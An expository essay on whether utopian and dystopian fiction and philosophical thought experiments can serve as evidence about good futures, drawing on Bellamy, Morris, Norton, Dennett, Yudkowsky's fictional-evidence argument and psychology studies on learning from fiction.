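# How much fiction and thought experiments can tell us about what a good future would be

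## What is being asked when a future is judged by a story?

Writers have described imaginary good societies at least since Plato, and these are usually called utopias, after Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516. Readers use such books, along with novels about terrible societies and philosophers' short invented cases, to decide what sort of future is worth wanting. When somebody likes or dislikes an imagined world, how strong is that reaction as evidence of whether the world would be good? Philosophers have studied parts of this question under the headings of thought experiment, imagination and moral intuition, and psychologists have studied other parts, such as how well people predict their own feelings.

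One example is an 1889 dispute over *Looking Backward*, a novel the American writer Edward Bellamy had published the year before. In it, a man falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in Boston in 2000. By then the nation has peacefully taken over all industry. Everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds, education is free, the state guarantees every worker a job, and people retire at forty-five. According to Jacobin's *Bellamy and Morris's Dueling Utopias* (2025), the book had sold half a million copies by 1891, more than any other American book of the century except *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, and admirers founded more than 162 clubs to promote its ideas.

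William Morris, the English designer, poet and socialist, strongly disliked Bellamy's imagined future, though he wanted much of what Bellamy wanted, including equal reward for labour. In his review, reprinted in *A Review and a Foreword by William Morris* (*Science Fiction Studies*, 1976), he complains that Bellamy can imagine nothing better for us than "a machine-life". Although Bellamy assures his readers that people choose their work freely and do not find it a burden, Morris came away with the impression of a huge standing army under tight drill. Yet he conceded that Bellamy's ideal, if it could be achieved, would be a great improvement on the society of his own day.

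Several explanations fit this reaction. Bellamy's Boston might be a bad place to live. It might be better than the London of 1889 but still fall well short of the best available, which is close to what Morris wrote. Morris might not have believed the assurance that the inhabitants were content. Or the reaction might have more to do with Morris himself, who thought great cities were the worst possible places to live and might have disliked any version of Boston. He held that the only safe way to read a utopia was as "the expression of the temperament of its author", but a reader's dislike of a utopia can also express the reader's temperament.

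The philosopher and psychologist William James had a similar reaction to a real place. In *Talks To Teachers On Psychology* (1899), he describes visiting the Assembly Grounds at Chautauqua, a lakeside town of several thousand people with a college, a chorus of seven hundred voices, every kind of sport, and no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. He went for a day and stayed a week, spellbound. On leaving, he caught himself saying "Ouf! what a relief!", and he found the place tame, second-rate and without danger or struggle. Then, on the train near Buffalo, he saw a workman high on an iron construction and decided that he had been judging life as a remote spectator, able to recognise heroism only when it looked as it does in romances. He still granted that little moral effort was visible at Chautauqua, but he was now sure that the people there had inner struggles he had not seen. James had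 lived in his utopia for a week, which no reader can do with Bellamy's, and he still came to think that his first verdict was partly mistaken.

### Some definitions

A *utopia* is a described society that its author or its inhabitants present as ideal or far better than ours, such as the one in Bellamy's *Looking Backward*. It need not be perfect. Lyman Tower Sargent (2006), in *In Defense of Utopia*, objects to the word "perfect" because More did not claim perfection for his island and Bellamy wrote a sequel in which his society had changed. A utopia also need not appeal to a modern reader. More's Utopians enslave people for leaving town without permission. In another of Sargent's examples, an English dialogue of 1579, a judge who takes a bribe has his leg sawn off with a wooden saw.

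A *eutopia* is a world that really would be very good, whether or not its description appeals to us. Sargent instead defines a eutopia by what its author intended the reader to think of it. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) also defines the word by the world's actual value, but sets a much higher bar, requiring at least 90% of the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve. The paper describes a "Common-sense utopia" that many people would accept as an example of a eutopia. A hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. This world is certainly a utopia, but it may not be a eutopia in the paper's demanding sense. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this world could have a serious moral flaw that its inhabitants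 did not notice. It might be far too small, if what matters is how many flourishing lives there are.

A *dystopia* is a society that an author presents as very bad, such as the Britain of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A society can be both a utopia and a dystopia if its inhabitants praise it but its author condemns it, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

An *intuition* is a judgement about a case that seems right without being inferred from a stated argument. Most people who read about the wooden saw judge at once that the punishment is wrong, without inferring this from a theory of punishment. The judgement is different from the shudder that may come with it, since someone can shudder at a description of surgery and still judge that the surgery is good.

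A *thought experiment* is an imagined case that someone uses to test or support a general claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) gives the example of Galileo's falling bodies. Aristotle's theory predicts that heavier objects fall faster. If a light object is tied to a heavy one, the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy object alone, because the light one holds it back, but also faster, because the pair weighs more. The theory therefore contradicts itself, and no physical test is needed to show this. Philosophers have also counted whole works of fiction as thought experiments, and *Thought Experiments* (Stuart 2020) lists *Animal Farm*, *Huckleberry Finn* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* among the examples. Daniel Dennett calls a thought experiment an "intuition pump" when its author built it to draw out one particular intuition.

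### Possible, likely, good

People use stories about the future to support at least three kinds of claim. One is that a certain world is possible. A *predictive claim* is that it is likely or would follow from some policy, and an *evaluative claim* is that it would be good or bad. The last two are easy to confuse. James T. Presley, who compiled a list of 97 imaginary societies and voyages in the 1870s, defined "utopias" proper as works about conditions that their authors thought it "probable or desirable" for humanity to reach (quoted in Fitting 2009, *A Short History of Utopian Studies*). Many futures are only one of these. John Stuart Mill distinguished the two in a joke in the House of Commons in 1868, which Sargent records. Mill said that people call a scheme utopian when it is too good to be practicable, but that the government's policy was too bad to be practicable, so its authors ought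 to be called "dys-topians".

A story gives some fallible evidence about whether a society is possible. If an author describes a society at length and no contradiction turns up, that counts a little in favour of its being possible, while a contradiction would count heavily against it. But novels leave most things out. Morris noticed that Bellamy said nothing about the future of the family, and a society that seems workable in a novel may fail because of something its author left out. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as a leading pessimist on this question, doubts that imagination gives us an accurate understanding of scenarios far from the practical business of everyday life. There is also more than one kind of possibility. A world can be free of contradiction but break the laws of physics, or obey those laws but be unachievable for any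 actual population.

Invented events are not evidence for predictive claims. Suppose a chapter shows nationalised industry running without waste. Bellamy could have written it whether or not nationalised industry would run that way, and a hostile novelist could just as easily have written the opposite, so the chapter doesn't help us decide which is true. An inspector's report on a real factory is evidence because, if the inspector is honest, its contents depend on what happened there. Someone who treats a novelist's inventions as observed instances is relying on *fictional evidence*.

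A book can still contain good reasons for a prediction. When Bellamy defended his forecast of rapid change, he cited historical precedents rather than the happy Bostonians of his own novel. German unity had looked hopelessly distant in 1864 and was complete seven years later. A few so-called visionaries had founded an anti-slavery society in Boston in 1832, and it disbanded in 1870 with its programme carried out. Bellamy added that these precedents did not prove his own transformation was coming. Morris disputed the forecast. Bellamy expected the great private monopolies to merge into one, which the people would then take over, but Morris thought it more likely that monopolies would go on breaking up and re-forming.

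Readers know in principle that invented events are invented, just as someone who imagines winning the lottery does not expect to find a million dollars at the cash machine. But what people imagine can still affect how they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who imagines a tiger in the kitchen and then hesitates to go in. Morris feared a similar effect on Bellamy's readers, who would take his speculations as facts whether or not they liked his future. Those who liked it would act on the speculations, while those who disliked it would conclude that this was what socialism meant and refuse to help.

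An evaluative claim has a different, conditional form: *if* a world like this came about, it would be good, or bad. A reader can judge it cruel to sentence judges to have their legs sawn off without finding a court that does this, and finding one would not make the judgement any firmer. So the events of a story don't seem to need to be real for a reaction to them to bear on their value. But the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what a person values, so nobody can know beforehand by imagination alone how much they will value the result. The same may well be true of becoming a citizen of a very different world.

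A negative reaction to an imagined future can mix predictions with evaluations. Some of Morris's objections to *Looking Backward* depend on his own forecasts. When he protests about the retirement age, "Think of a man of forty-five changing all his habits suddenly", he assumes that the change would go badly, whereas Bellamy describes people who enjoy it. Morris also predicted that labour-saving machines would create new wants and leave people working about as hard as before. If he was wrong on both points, part of his complaint fails, but his view that work ought to be a pleasure in itself is unaffected. Readers can test whether a dislike is evaluative by asking whether they would still have it if everything worked exactly as the author describes.

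A "good" future can mean one that is better than the present or one that is close to the best. Morris thought Bellamy's future was better than the present but worse than the one he hoped for. A reader's recoil from a fictional world may be decent evidence that it falls short of the best without being any evidence that it is worse than what we have.

### How much a reaction should move an opinion

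Even a purely evaluative recoil can be strong evidence, weak evidence or none. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The odds one should give the hypothesis after the observation are the odds one gave it before, multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose that before reading a description of a world, a person gives a 50% probability (odds of 1 to 1) to the hypothesis that the world would be good. The observation is that the person dislikes the world after reading the description. All the numbers here are illustrative and don't come from a survey.

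Suppose first that readers dislike 90% of bad worlds and 20% of good ones. If they dislike a world, the likelihood ratio is 20/90, or about 0.22, so the odds that the world is good fall from 1 to 0.22, and the probability falls from 50% to about 18%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 good worlds and 100 bad ones, readers dislike 20 good and 90 bad, and 20 out of 110 is about 18%.

Now suppose the world is unfamiliar, and readers dislike 80% of good unfamiliar worlds and still dislike 90% of bad ones. The ratio is 80/90, or about 0.89, so the probability that the world is good falls only from 50% to 47%. The reader may feel the same disgust as before, but it is much weaker evidence that the world is bad, because a good world would probably have caused it too.

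Finally, suppose an author has written the text so that any reader would recoil whether the world is good or bad, perhaps by using a miserable narrator and describing every meal as grey. The ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, because the recoil reflects the author's skill rather than the quality of the world.

| Situation | Dislike of bad worlds | Dislike of good worlds | Chance the world is good, after dislike | Chance the world is good, after liking |
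| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactions track value well | 90% | 20% | 18% | 89% |
| Good worlds are unfamiliar | 90% | 80% | 47% | 67% |
| Text makes everyone recoil | 100% | 100% | 50% | does not arise |

The last column follows from the same figures. In the unfamiliar case, readers like 20% of good worlds and 10% of bad ones. When a reader likes a world, the odds that it is good double, but when a reader dislikes it, they barely fall. The approval of a reader who is easily put off by strangeness is therefore more informative than their disapproval.

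In *Eutopia is Scary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argues that a much better future would shock us *because* it is better. He imagines Benjamin Franklin dropped into the early twenty-first century. Franklin might well agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. This gives some reason to take unfamiliar futures seriously, but the example is imaginary, so it cannot show how often people would dislike good worlds. Yudkowsky also warns against inferring that a future is good because it shocks us, since most possible changes are for the worse.

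That warning is about the starting probability, which the likelihood ratio leaves out. If only one in ten strange worlds is good, a reader's dislike of an unfamiliar world lowers the probability that it is good from 10% to about 9%. The reader is right to think the world is probably bad, but the dislike adds almost no evidence for that.

Adding more readers helps less than one might expect because their reactions aren't independent. If two people's reactions were independent, given whether the world is good, their ratios would multiply, and two dislikes in the favourable situation would bring 50% down to about 5%. But readers of one novel have all read the same words, and many live in the same century and had similar upbringings. Morris remarked that many thousands of people shared Bellamy's temperament, and half a million sales to people of one temperament provide much less evidence than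 half a million independent reactions would. So before anyone counts readers' recoil against a future, they need some idea of how often similar readers would also recoil from a good world described in a similar text.

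## How can an invented case count as evidence?

Physicists have sometimes answered questions about nature by imagining an experiment they never carried out. The usual example is Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. Other facts, such as a liquid's boiling point, can't be found this way. Philosophers of science disagree about where the knowledge comes from when an imagined experiment does work. The same puzzle arises for imaginary societies, which nobody has observed either.

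### Arguments in disguise

In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, John Norton argues that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in the form of a picture or a story. In his view, pure thought can only transform what people already know, so anything they learn about the world from a thought experiment must come from its premises, some of which may be unstated. Galileo, for example, imagined a cannonball tied to a musket ball to show that Aristotle's claim that heavier bodies fall faster leads to a contradiction. The argument also needs two premises from everyday experience with weights and ropes: that the pair weighs more than the cannonball alone, and that a slow body tied to a fast one holds it back. Galileo's opponents already believed all of this, so he didn't need to drop anything to make the argument.

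James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks that this account cannot explain how Galileo then concluded that all bodies fall at the same speed. The contradiction alone does not establish that. Brown points out that objects might have fallen according to their colour, with red things falling faster than blue ones. Tying two red things together doesn't make a redder thing, so that theory would not have contradicted itself. Galileo therefore reached a conclusion that is not a truth of logic without using new data. Brown thinks Galileo perceived a law of nature directly with his mind, much as some mathematicians believe they perceive facts about numbers. Brown accepts that such insight can be mistaken.

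A defender of Norton can reply that Galileo relied on an unstated premise, that nothing except weight could affect how fast a body falls. With that premise, it follows by ordinary inference that all bodies fall at the same speed. The premise is an assumption about the world, and it is false in air. Brown himself mentions that real cannonballs hit the ground before musket balls.

Brown also objects that even if Norton could rewrite every thought experiment as an argument, people might not be reasoning that way when they carry one out. People judge which of two men is bigger by looking at them, even if counting their molecules would always give the same answer. This is a fair point about psychology, but whether thought experiments count as evidence depends more on what happens when two of them conflict.

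Norton gives an ancient example. Archytas argued that the universe must be infinite, since a man at its edge could either stretch out his stick or find something in the way, and in both cases there would be more space beyond. Aristotle argued that an infinite universe could not rotate. He imagined an endless line turning with it, at first parallel to a second endless line and then crossing it. The lines have no first angle of crossing, since they would already have crossed at a smaller one, and Aristotle thought this absurd. If these are arguments, one with a false conclusion should have a false premise that someone can look for. Archytas assumed that a space with no edge must be infinite, but a circle has no edge and a finite length. Aristotle assumed that there must be a first angle of crossing, but there is no smallest number above zero. If the two men had instead reported what they saw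 with the mind's eye, it would be much harder to say which of them had misperceived. Norton observes that people know ordinary sight fails in dim light but have no comparable knowledge of when the mind's eye fails.

*Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) makes a deeper criticism, arguing that by Norton's own empiricist standards, a thought experiment's logical form never fully justifies its conclusion. But searching for hidden premises is useful even if that is correct, and even if Brown is right about Galileo.

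Norton confines his account to the sciences, though he expects it to apply elsewhere. We can try it on an invented town in the year 2300, where a council decides each resident's job, home and friends without giving them a say. The residents wear grey overalls, are all content for life, and don't want to leave. A reader might judge this town to be bad and conclude that contentment is not enough for a good society. Written out as an argument, the case has three premises: such a town is possible, everyone in it is content, and it is bad. The third premise is the reader's intuition, so the argument can't be more secure than that intuition.

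So the case does give us one new piece of information, which is how the reader judges it. That judgement may or may not be evidence about value. Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, argues that anyone who uses a case to support or refute an ethical claim relies on some view of how ethical claims can be justified. One such view is *reflective equilibrium*, in which people revise their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. On this view, a reader's intuition about the council town counts as some evidence, but the reader may give it up if it conflicts with enough of their other beliefs.

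### Dennett's intuition pumps

An author can influence which intuition a reader has, and Dennett coined the phrase "intuition pump" in 1980 to complain about this. His target was the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes it, someone who knows only English sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. People outside cannot tell the answers from a native speaker's, but the person in the room doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer following such rules would not understand anything either.

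Some researchers replied that the person is only one part of a system and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

*The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* reprints the 1980 passage in which Dennett calls an intuition pump a "persuader or pedagogical tool" rather than, typically, an engine of discovery. He thought Searle had obtained his intuitions by presenting the case misleadingly. He later used the term more kindly. In Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), he admits that his first use was derogatory, but he counts Plato's cave and Hobbes's state of nature as intuition pumps too and calls them the real legacy of the history of philosophy. By 2013 he was writing that some intuition pumps are excellent, some dubious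 and only a few downright deceptive.

Dennett also told Brockman that intuition pumps are stories, not arguments. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with Norton's view if a story leads the reader to an intuition that the reader then uses as a premise.

### Turning the knobs

Dennett took his test for a good intuition pump from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, his co-editor on *The Mind's I* (1981). The test is to vary the details of the story, or "turn all the knobs" in Hofstadter's words, and see whether it still produces the same intuition.

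The tester first identifies the feature that the author thinks produces the intuition. In Searle's Chinese room, this was the handling of symbols only by their shape. The tester then keeps that feature and changes the other details one at a time. Hofstadter and Dennett found at least five such details in the Chinese room: what the system is made of, how accurate the computation is, how big the system is, what sort of being is inside, and how fast it works. If changing a detail that should not matter removes the intuition, that detail was probably producing it.

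In his 2013 book, Dennett changes the level at which the reader looks at the program in Searle's Chinese room. It seems obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese if the reader pictures a man shuffling paper, but less obvious if the reader thinks about everything a system would need to hold a real conversation. Dennett claims only that Searle has failed to prove that the system couldn't understand, not that this proves it does.

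Even the wording of a thought experiment can affect the intuition it produces. Hofstadter complained that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" made readers underestimate the size of the program by many orders of magnitude. But he misquoted the phrase as "a few slips", and Searle protested that the change misrepresented his whole argument. Dennett replied that if so small a change could determine whether the thought experiment worked, readers ought to know about it.

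Searle also varied the details of his Chinese room. He put the room inside a robot, replaced the paper with water pipes, and replaced the man with a gymnasium full of people, and each time he found it obvious that nothing understood Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the debate inconclusive. This test depends on the intuitions of whoever runs it, so opponents can get different results from the same change.

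The same procedure works on the council town. Suppose its author thinks the town is bad because the residents have no say in their own lives.

| Change to the case | If the reader no longer dislikes the town, the likely cause was |
| --- | --- |
| The overalls are bright instead of grey | The bleak picture |
| Village elders decide, not a council | Associations with bureaucracy |
| The year is 1300, not 2300 | The strangeness of the future |
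| Residents choose their own jobs, homes and friends | The lack of choice |

The last row removes the feature the author cares about, the lack of choice. If a reader still dislikes the town, that feature cannot be the whole explanation.

Deciding which details should not matter isn't always easy, and Hofstadter and Dennett call such decisions "matters of delicate judgment". If the author adds that anyone who comes to want a different life can move elsewhere, some readers will stop objecting. But freedom to leave may well be morally important, in which case the new reaction is evidence about value rather than a sign that the original case was flawed.

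An intuition can also survive every change to a case and still be wrong, because changing the details can help a reader detect a confound in one version but not a prejudice they bring to all of them. A Victorian who thought women unfit to vote, for example, would have disliked every version of a society in which they voted, whatever its clothes, date or form of government.

### One case can refute a principle but not establish one

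The principle that contentment is always enough for a good society is a claim about every possible society, so a single possible society that is contented but bad would refute it. That society doesn't have to be likely, or to have existed. Malmgren (2011) describes philosophical thought experiments in general as tests of this kind, in which a philosopher checks a theory's claim about what must be the case against an intuitive verdict on an imaginary case. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a perfect simulated life, is a well-known attempt to refute the view that only experiences matter.

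One bad example does very little to support the claim that contented, managed societies are generally bad. Suppose there are a thousand possible kinds of contented, managed society and 999 of them are good. A novelist could still write about the bad one, and readers would be right to dislike it and to conclude that contentment is not always enough. But if they concluded that such societies are generally bad, they would be wrong about the other 999. Ten more novels about the same kind of society would not help, since novelists choose their examples rather than drawing them at random.

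Galileo could draw a general conclusion from one cannonball and one musket ball because nothing in his reasoning depended on which two objects he chose. But whether a society is good usually depends on its details, such as whether people can leave or who sits on the council, so a verdict on one town doesn't automatically apply to another.

The refutation is only as strong as the judgement that the town is bad. Suppose that this town is the only serious test of the principle, so that the principle is true if the town is good and false if it is bad. With the illustrative figures used earlier, disliking the town lowers the probability of the principle from 50% to about 18% if the reader's reactions track value well, but only to 47% if the reader also dislikes most good unfamiliar worlds. A defender can also weaken the principle to the claim that contentment is *usually* enough, which no single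 case refutes.

If an invented society still seems bad after an author changes everything except the lack of choice, the case gives some support to the claim that lack of choice counts against a society. This claim is weaker than saying that every society without choice is bad, because other features might outweigh the loss.

### Validity and outlandishness

Social scientists ask whether the factor they were testing caused an experiment's result (*internal validity*) and whether the result will hold outside the laboratory (*external validity*). In a 2016 paper, the philosopher James Wilson applied this distinction to thought experiments in ethics. A case has internal validity if the reader's judgement is a response to the feature being tested, and external validity if that judgement also holds in other situations, especially real ones.

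The council town has problems of both kinds. A reader may not believe that everyone is content and may imagine that some residents are miserable but afraid to admit it. The reader's dislike of the town is then a response to hidden misery, and the case has not tested whether contentment is enough. The author can improve internal validity by adding that a perfect test of happiness has confirmed that everyone is content. But this makes the town less realistic, because no real government has such a test, and one of the main dangers of real councils is that they can be wrong about how people feel.

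The seriousness of external invalidity depends on what the author wants to show. The town need not resemble a real one if the aim is to refute a principle about all possible societies, but it needs to resemble the likely results of a planned housing policy if the aim is to argue against that policy. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) similarly argues that critics should assess a case by its role in an argument. The paper accepts that imaginary cases can suffer from both kinds of problem but doesn't regard this as a decisive objection to using them.

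Cases about the future can be much stranger than the council town. *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (Elster, 2011) examines two arguments against using cases with things like ray guns and non-existent creatures. The first is that moral principles exist to guide action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. Elster thinks this argument has an important flaw. One reason to agree is that anyone choosing between distant futures needs principles that work in conditions unlike the present. The second argument is that people cannot apply their moral competence to such cases. Elster finds this plausible, but he thinks the limit is people's imagination. They might judge an outlandish case perfectly well if they could imagine it, but often they can't, so they judge something else.

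Suppose that the residents of the council town live for ten thousand years and share all their memories. That sentence is easy to understand, but a reader will probably picture ordinary people who have become very old and keep overhearing each other. That sounds dreadful, but disliking this picture is little evidence about the town described. Readers can check whether they have imagined the town itself by asking simple questions about an ordinary day there. Would a quarrel between two people make sense if each remembered it from the other's side? Would they want privacy? A reader with no idea how to answer has probably not imagined the case. Some philosophers doubt intuitions about unusual cases even when readers can imagine the cases.

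Dennett instead holds that a thought experiment is less useful the further it departs from reality, and he dismisses cases such as a cow giving birth to a creature identical to a shark. Derek Parfit likewise separated "deeply impossible" cases, which break the laws of nature, from "merely technically impossible" ones, as *Experiment THIS!* recounts. But whether a case is physically possible is a separate question from how easy it is to imagine. A ray gun may be physically impossible, but we can easily imagine someone shooting a stranger with one and judge that this is wrong. A city of ten million people without money breaks no law of nature, yet it is very hard to imagine in working detail. *Experiment THIS!* finds this contrast within *Star Trek*, whose moral problems are much easier to apply to real life than its economics, because machines called replicators have abolished scarcity. For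 judging futures, Elster's test is more useful than Dennett's. *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* also puts less weight on whether a case is possible than on the argument around it.

### A paragraph or a novel

The description of the council town is only a few sentences long, so an author can change any one of them and ask the question again. A novel about the same town would have characters, a plot and a narrator's tone, any of which might make a reader dislike the place. An author couldn't easily write a second version that differed only in who sits on the council.

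But a short case leaves out nearly everything about the town, so readers fill the gaps themselves, and two readers may end up judging different towns. A novelist can describe what happens when a resident falls in love with someone the council hasn't assigned, or how children learn that they will never choose a job. Such detail helps with Elster's problem by giving readers more to imagine with, and it also lets them judge the society for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, a scenario, once imagined, can lead to results that run counter to the narrative that introduced it. Something like this happened when Morris read Bellamy's praise of Boston and pictured an army under drill.

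The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks that novels and thought experiments work in the same way. In *Understanding* (1993), she calls thought experiments "scientific fictions" and literary fictions "aesthetic thought experiments". Both, she thinks, work by *exemplification*. Something exemplifies a feature if it has the feature and also refers to it, as a tailor's swatch has a colour and is used to show customers that colour. The paint in every painting was once sticky, but most painters do not draw attention to this. Jackson Pollock's *Number One*, with its clots, streaks and dribbles, exemplifies the stickiness of paint. In Elgin's view, experiments work similarly, and the Michelson–Morley experiment exemplifies the constancy of the speed of light. A novel about the council town could likewise make readers notice what it is like to have others decide everything, which they might overlook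 in a summary.

One objection is that people treat the details of novels and thought experiments very differently. Most details in a thought experiment are disposable. Norton remarks that the lift in one of Einstein's thought experiments could be made of wood, steel or brass, and nobody would think that this changed the experiment. A critic who said the same about the characters and sentences of a novel would have misunderstood it. If a reader extracts a testable case from the novel, that case is the thought experiment, and the reader must vary its details as with any other. Elgin can answer that the rest of the novel made the important feature noticeable. That is a good reason to read novels when looking for features of a society that might matter. But a reader who has noticed a feature still has to find out whether it makes a society worse, and how often real societies would have it.

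## What goes wrong when fiction is used to predict the future?

Films and novels often come up when people argue about the future, though few people would claim that they are evidence about it. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complains that more than half the time he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first response mentions the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He calls this mistake generalising from fictional evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the name to a talk he gave in 2003. Nobody in these conversations says that the films are true, so Yudkowsky has to explain why bringing them up is a mistake, and he gives several separate reasons.

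### Yudkowsky's argument

Storytellers choose events that people will enjoy, which usually means conflict, even if those events are unlikely. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an invasion of monsters or robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Anyone who judged how likely disasters are by how often they appear in films would therefore overestimate the likelihood of those that make good plots.

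A careful reader could try to correct for this bias, for example by discounting heroic victories. Yudkowsky thinks such corrections are not enough, because a story has no probability distribution. In a parody, he gives a hero a weapon that has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being an iron crowbar and a 45% chance of being a black discus. Real novelists have to choose one weapon. A novelist will write the same sentence whether they are 30% or 99% confident in a detail, so readers can't tell how sure the author was.

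People often refer to all the details of a fictional future by one short label. "A future like *The Matrix*" sounds like a single claim, but it includes at least the claims that machines become intelligent, defeat humanity in a war, keep people in capsules, and feed them a simulated world. Someone who debates whether this future will happen may never examine each claim separately.

Yudkowsky also objects that the film singles out this future, which he calls a "100-bit proposition", before there is evidence to justify doing so. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so picking out one future from 2^100 equally likely ones takes about a hundred bits. After 98 bits, the odds in favour of that future are about 1 to 4, which makes it a serious candidate, and only five more bits raise them to 8 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make that future worth discussing. People who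 start by asking whether machines will put us in capsules have skipped this stage, since they are considering the idea only because a screenwriter thought of it.

The figure of 100 bits is an illustration, and it depends on how much of the film a speaker has in mind. Someone who mentions *The Matrix* might only mean that machines could come to dominate people, which is a much broader claim and would need far less evidence to be worth considering. But Yudkowsky thinks the film still affects the discussion, because people who begin with it tend to imagine a war between humans and machines and ask who will win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of artificial mind are possible or how much depends on how the first ones start out.

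His last point is that people treat remembered stories as historical cases, even though they don't literally believe them. Nobody who had watched the *Terminator* films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997. Yet when Yudkowsky says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet. Similarly, people who have watched the Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, expect anyone with a computer connected to their brain to be cold, without asking how anyone could know that such a connection makes people less kind.

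### The cost of detail

Suppose a novel set in 2100 contains ten independent predictions, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. With twenty such predictions, it is about 1%.

Predictions in a well-constructed story are rarely independent. For example, a society that has abolished money is more likely than others to have abolished banks. Links like this raise the chance that all the predictions come true together, but that chance can't exceed the chance of the least likely prediction, which here is 80%. On average, eight of the ten predictions will still be right, so a story that is very probably false as a whole can be mostly accurate.

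Added detail often makes a scenario seem more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in July 1982 with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. They asked the others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

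The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events in it. Tversky and Kahneman found it among 245 students whom they asked about a flood in North America that would drown more than a thousand people. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood, but 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applies the result to futurists, whose detailed future histories might persuade people to accept many unsupported claims at once because a few of them sound strong.

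No forecaster in Istanbul answered both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland might have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't considered. In that case, their higher estimate was sensible and the others' was too low. This is a fair objection to calling the forecasters irrational. Still, mentioning one plausible cause more than tripled the estimate, and good novelists give plausible causes for nearly everything that happens in their stories.

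The fallacy also occurs when the same people answer both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. When 117 students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. A reader who finds a fictional future convincing could similarly picture a hundred possible futures and ask in how many of them every detail of the story would come true.

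### Do readers absorb what they read?

Yudkowsky uses anecdotes to support his claims about how films affect people, but psychologists have tested whether readers take their beliefs from fiction. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments in which people read short stories containing true and false claims about the world, then took a general knowledge test. People were more likely to give an answer if they had read it in a story, whether it was true or false, and reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect. Readers were aware of using the stories, but reading also made them more likely to think they had known the answers before the experiment, even when the answers were false and people rarely gave them without having read them.

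Later experiments found the effect again, and it was hard to prevent. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning students that the stories contained errors did not make them rely on the stories any less, and neither did using stories written for much younger readers. A third experiment reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A second paper called *Learning facts from fiction*, by Marsh, Balota and Roediger, found the effect in healthy older adults. Knowing the right answer doesn't seem to protect readers either. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people picked up errors from stories even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest level of confidence.

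These experiments used facts such as the capital of Russia. Relying on a novel for such facts is often reasonable, because most authors have no reason to get them wrong. But Yudkowsky is worried about a story's central events, which the author invented.

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, came closer to testing this. They measured *transportation*, or absorption in a story, with a questionnaire about attention, emotion and mental images. In their first experiment, 97 people read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The more absorbed readers then gave higher estimates of how often stabbings happen, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The difference was about 0.3 in two further experiments with 69 and 274 people. More absorbed readers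 also tended to favour tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, but this difference was less reliable.

Absorption might not have caused these beliefs, since people who already thought the world was violent might have found the story more absorbing. Green and Brock checked this by asking 50 people about their beliefs several weeks before they read the story, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a fourth experiment, with 258 people and a different story, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and readers' beliefs then agreed less with the story. Absorption may affect beliefs by making readers less likely to doubt what they read. When Green and Brock asked readers in their second experiment to circle any part of the story that rang false, the more absorbed readers circled fewer parts.

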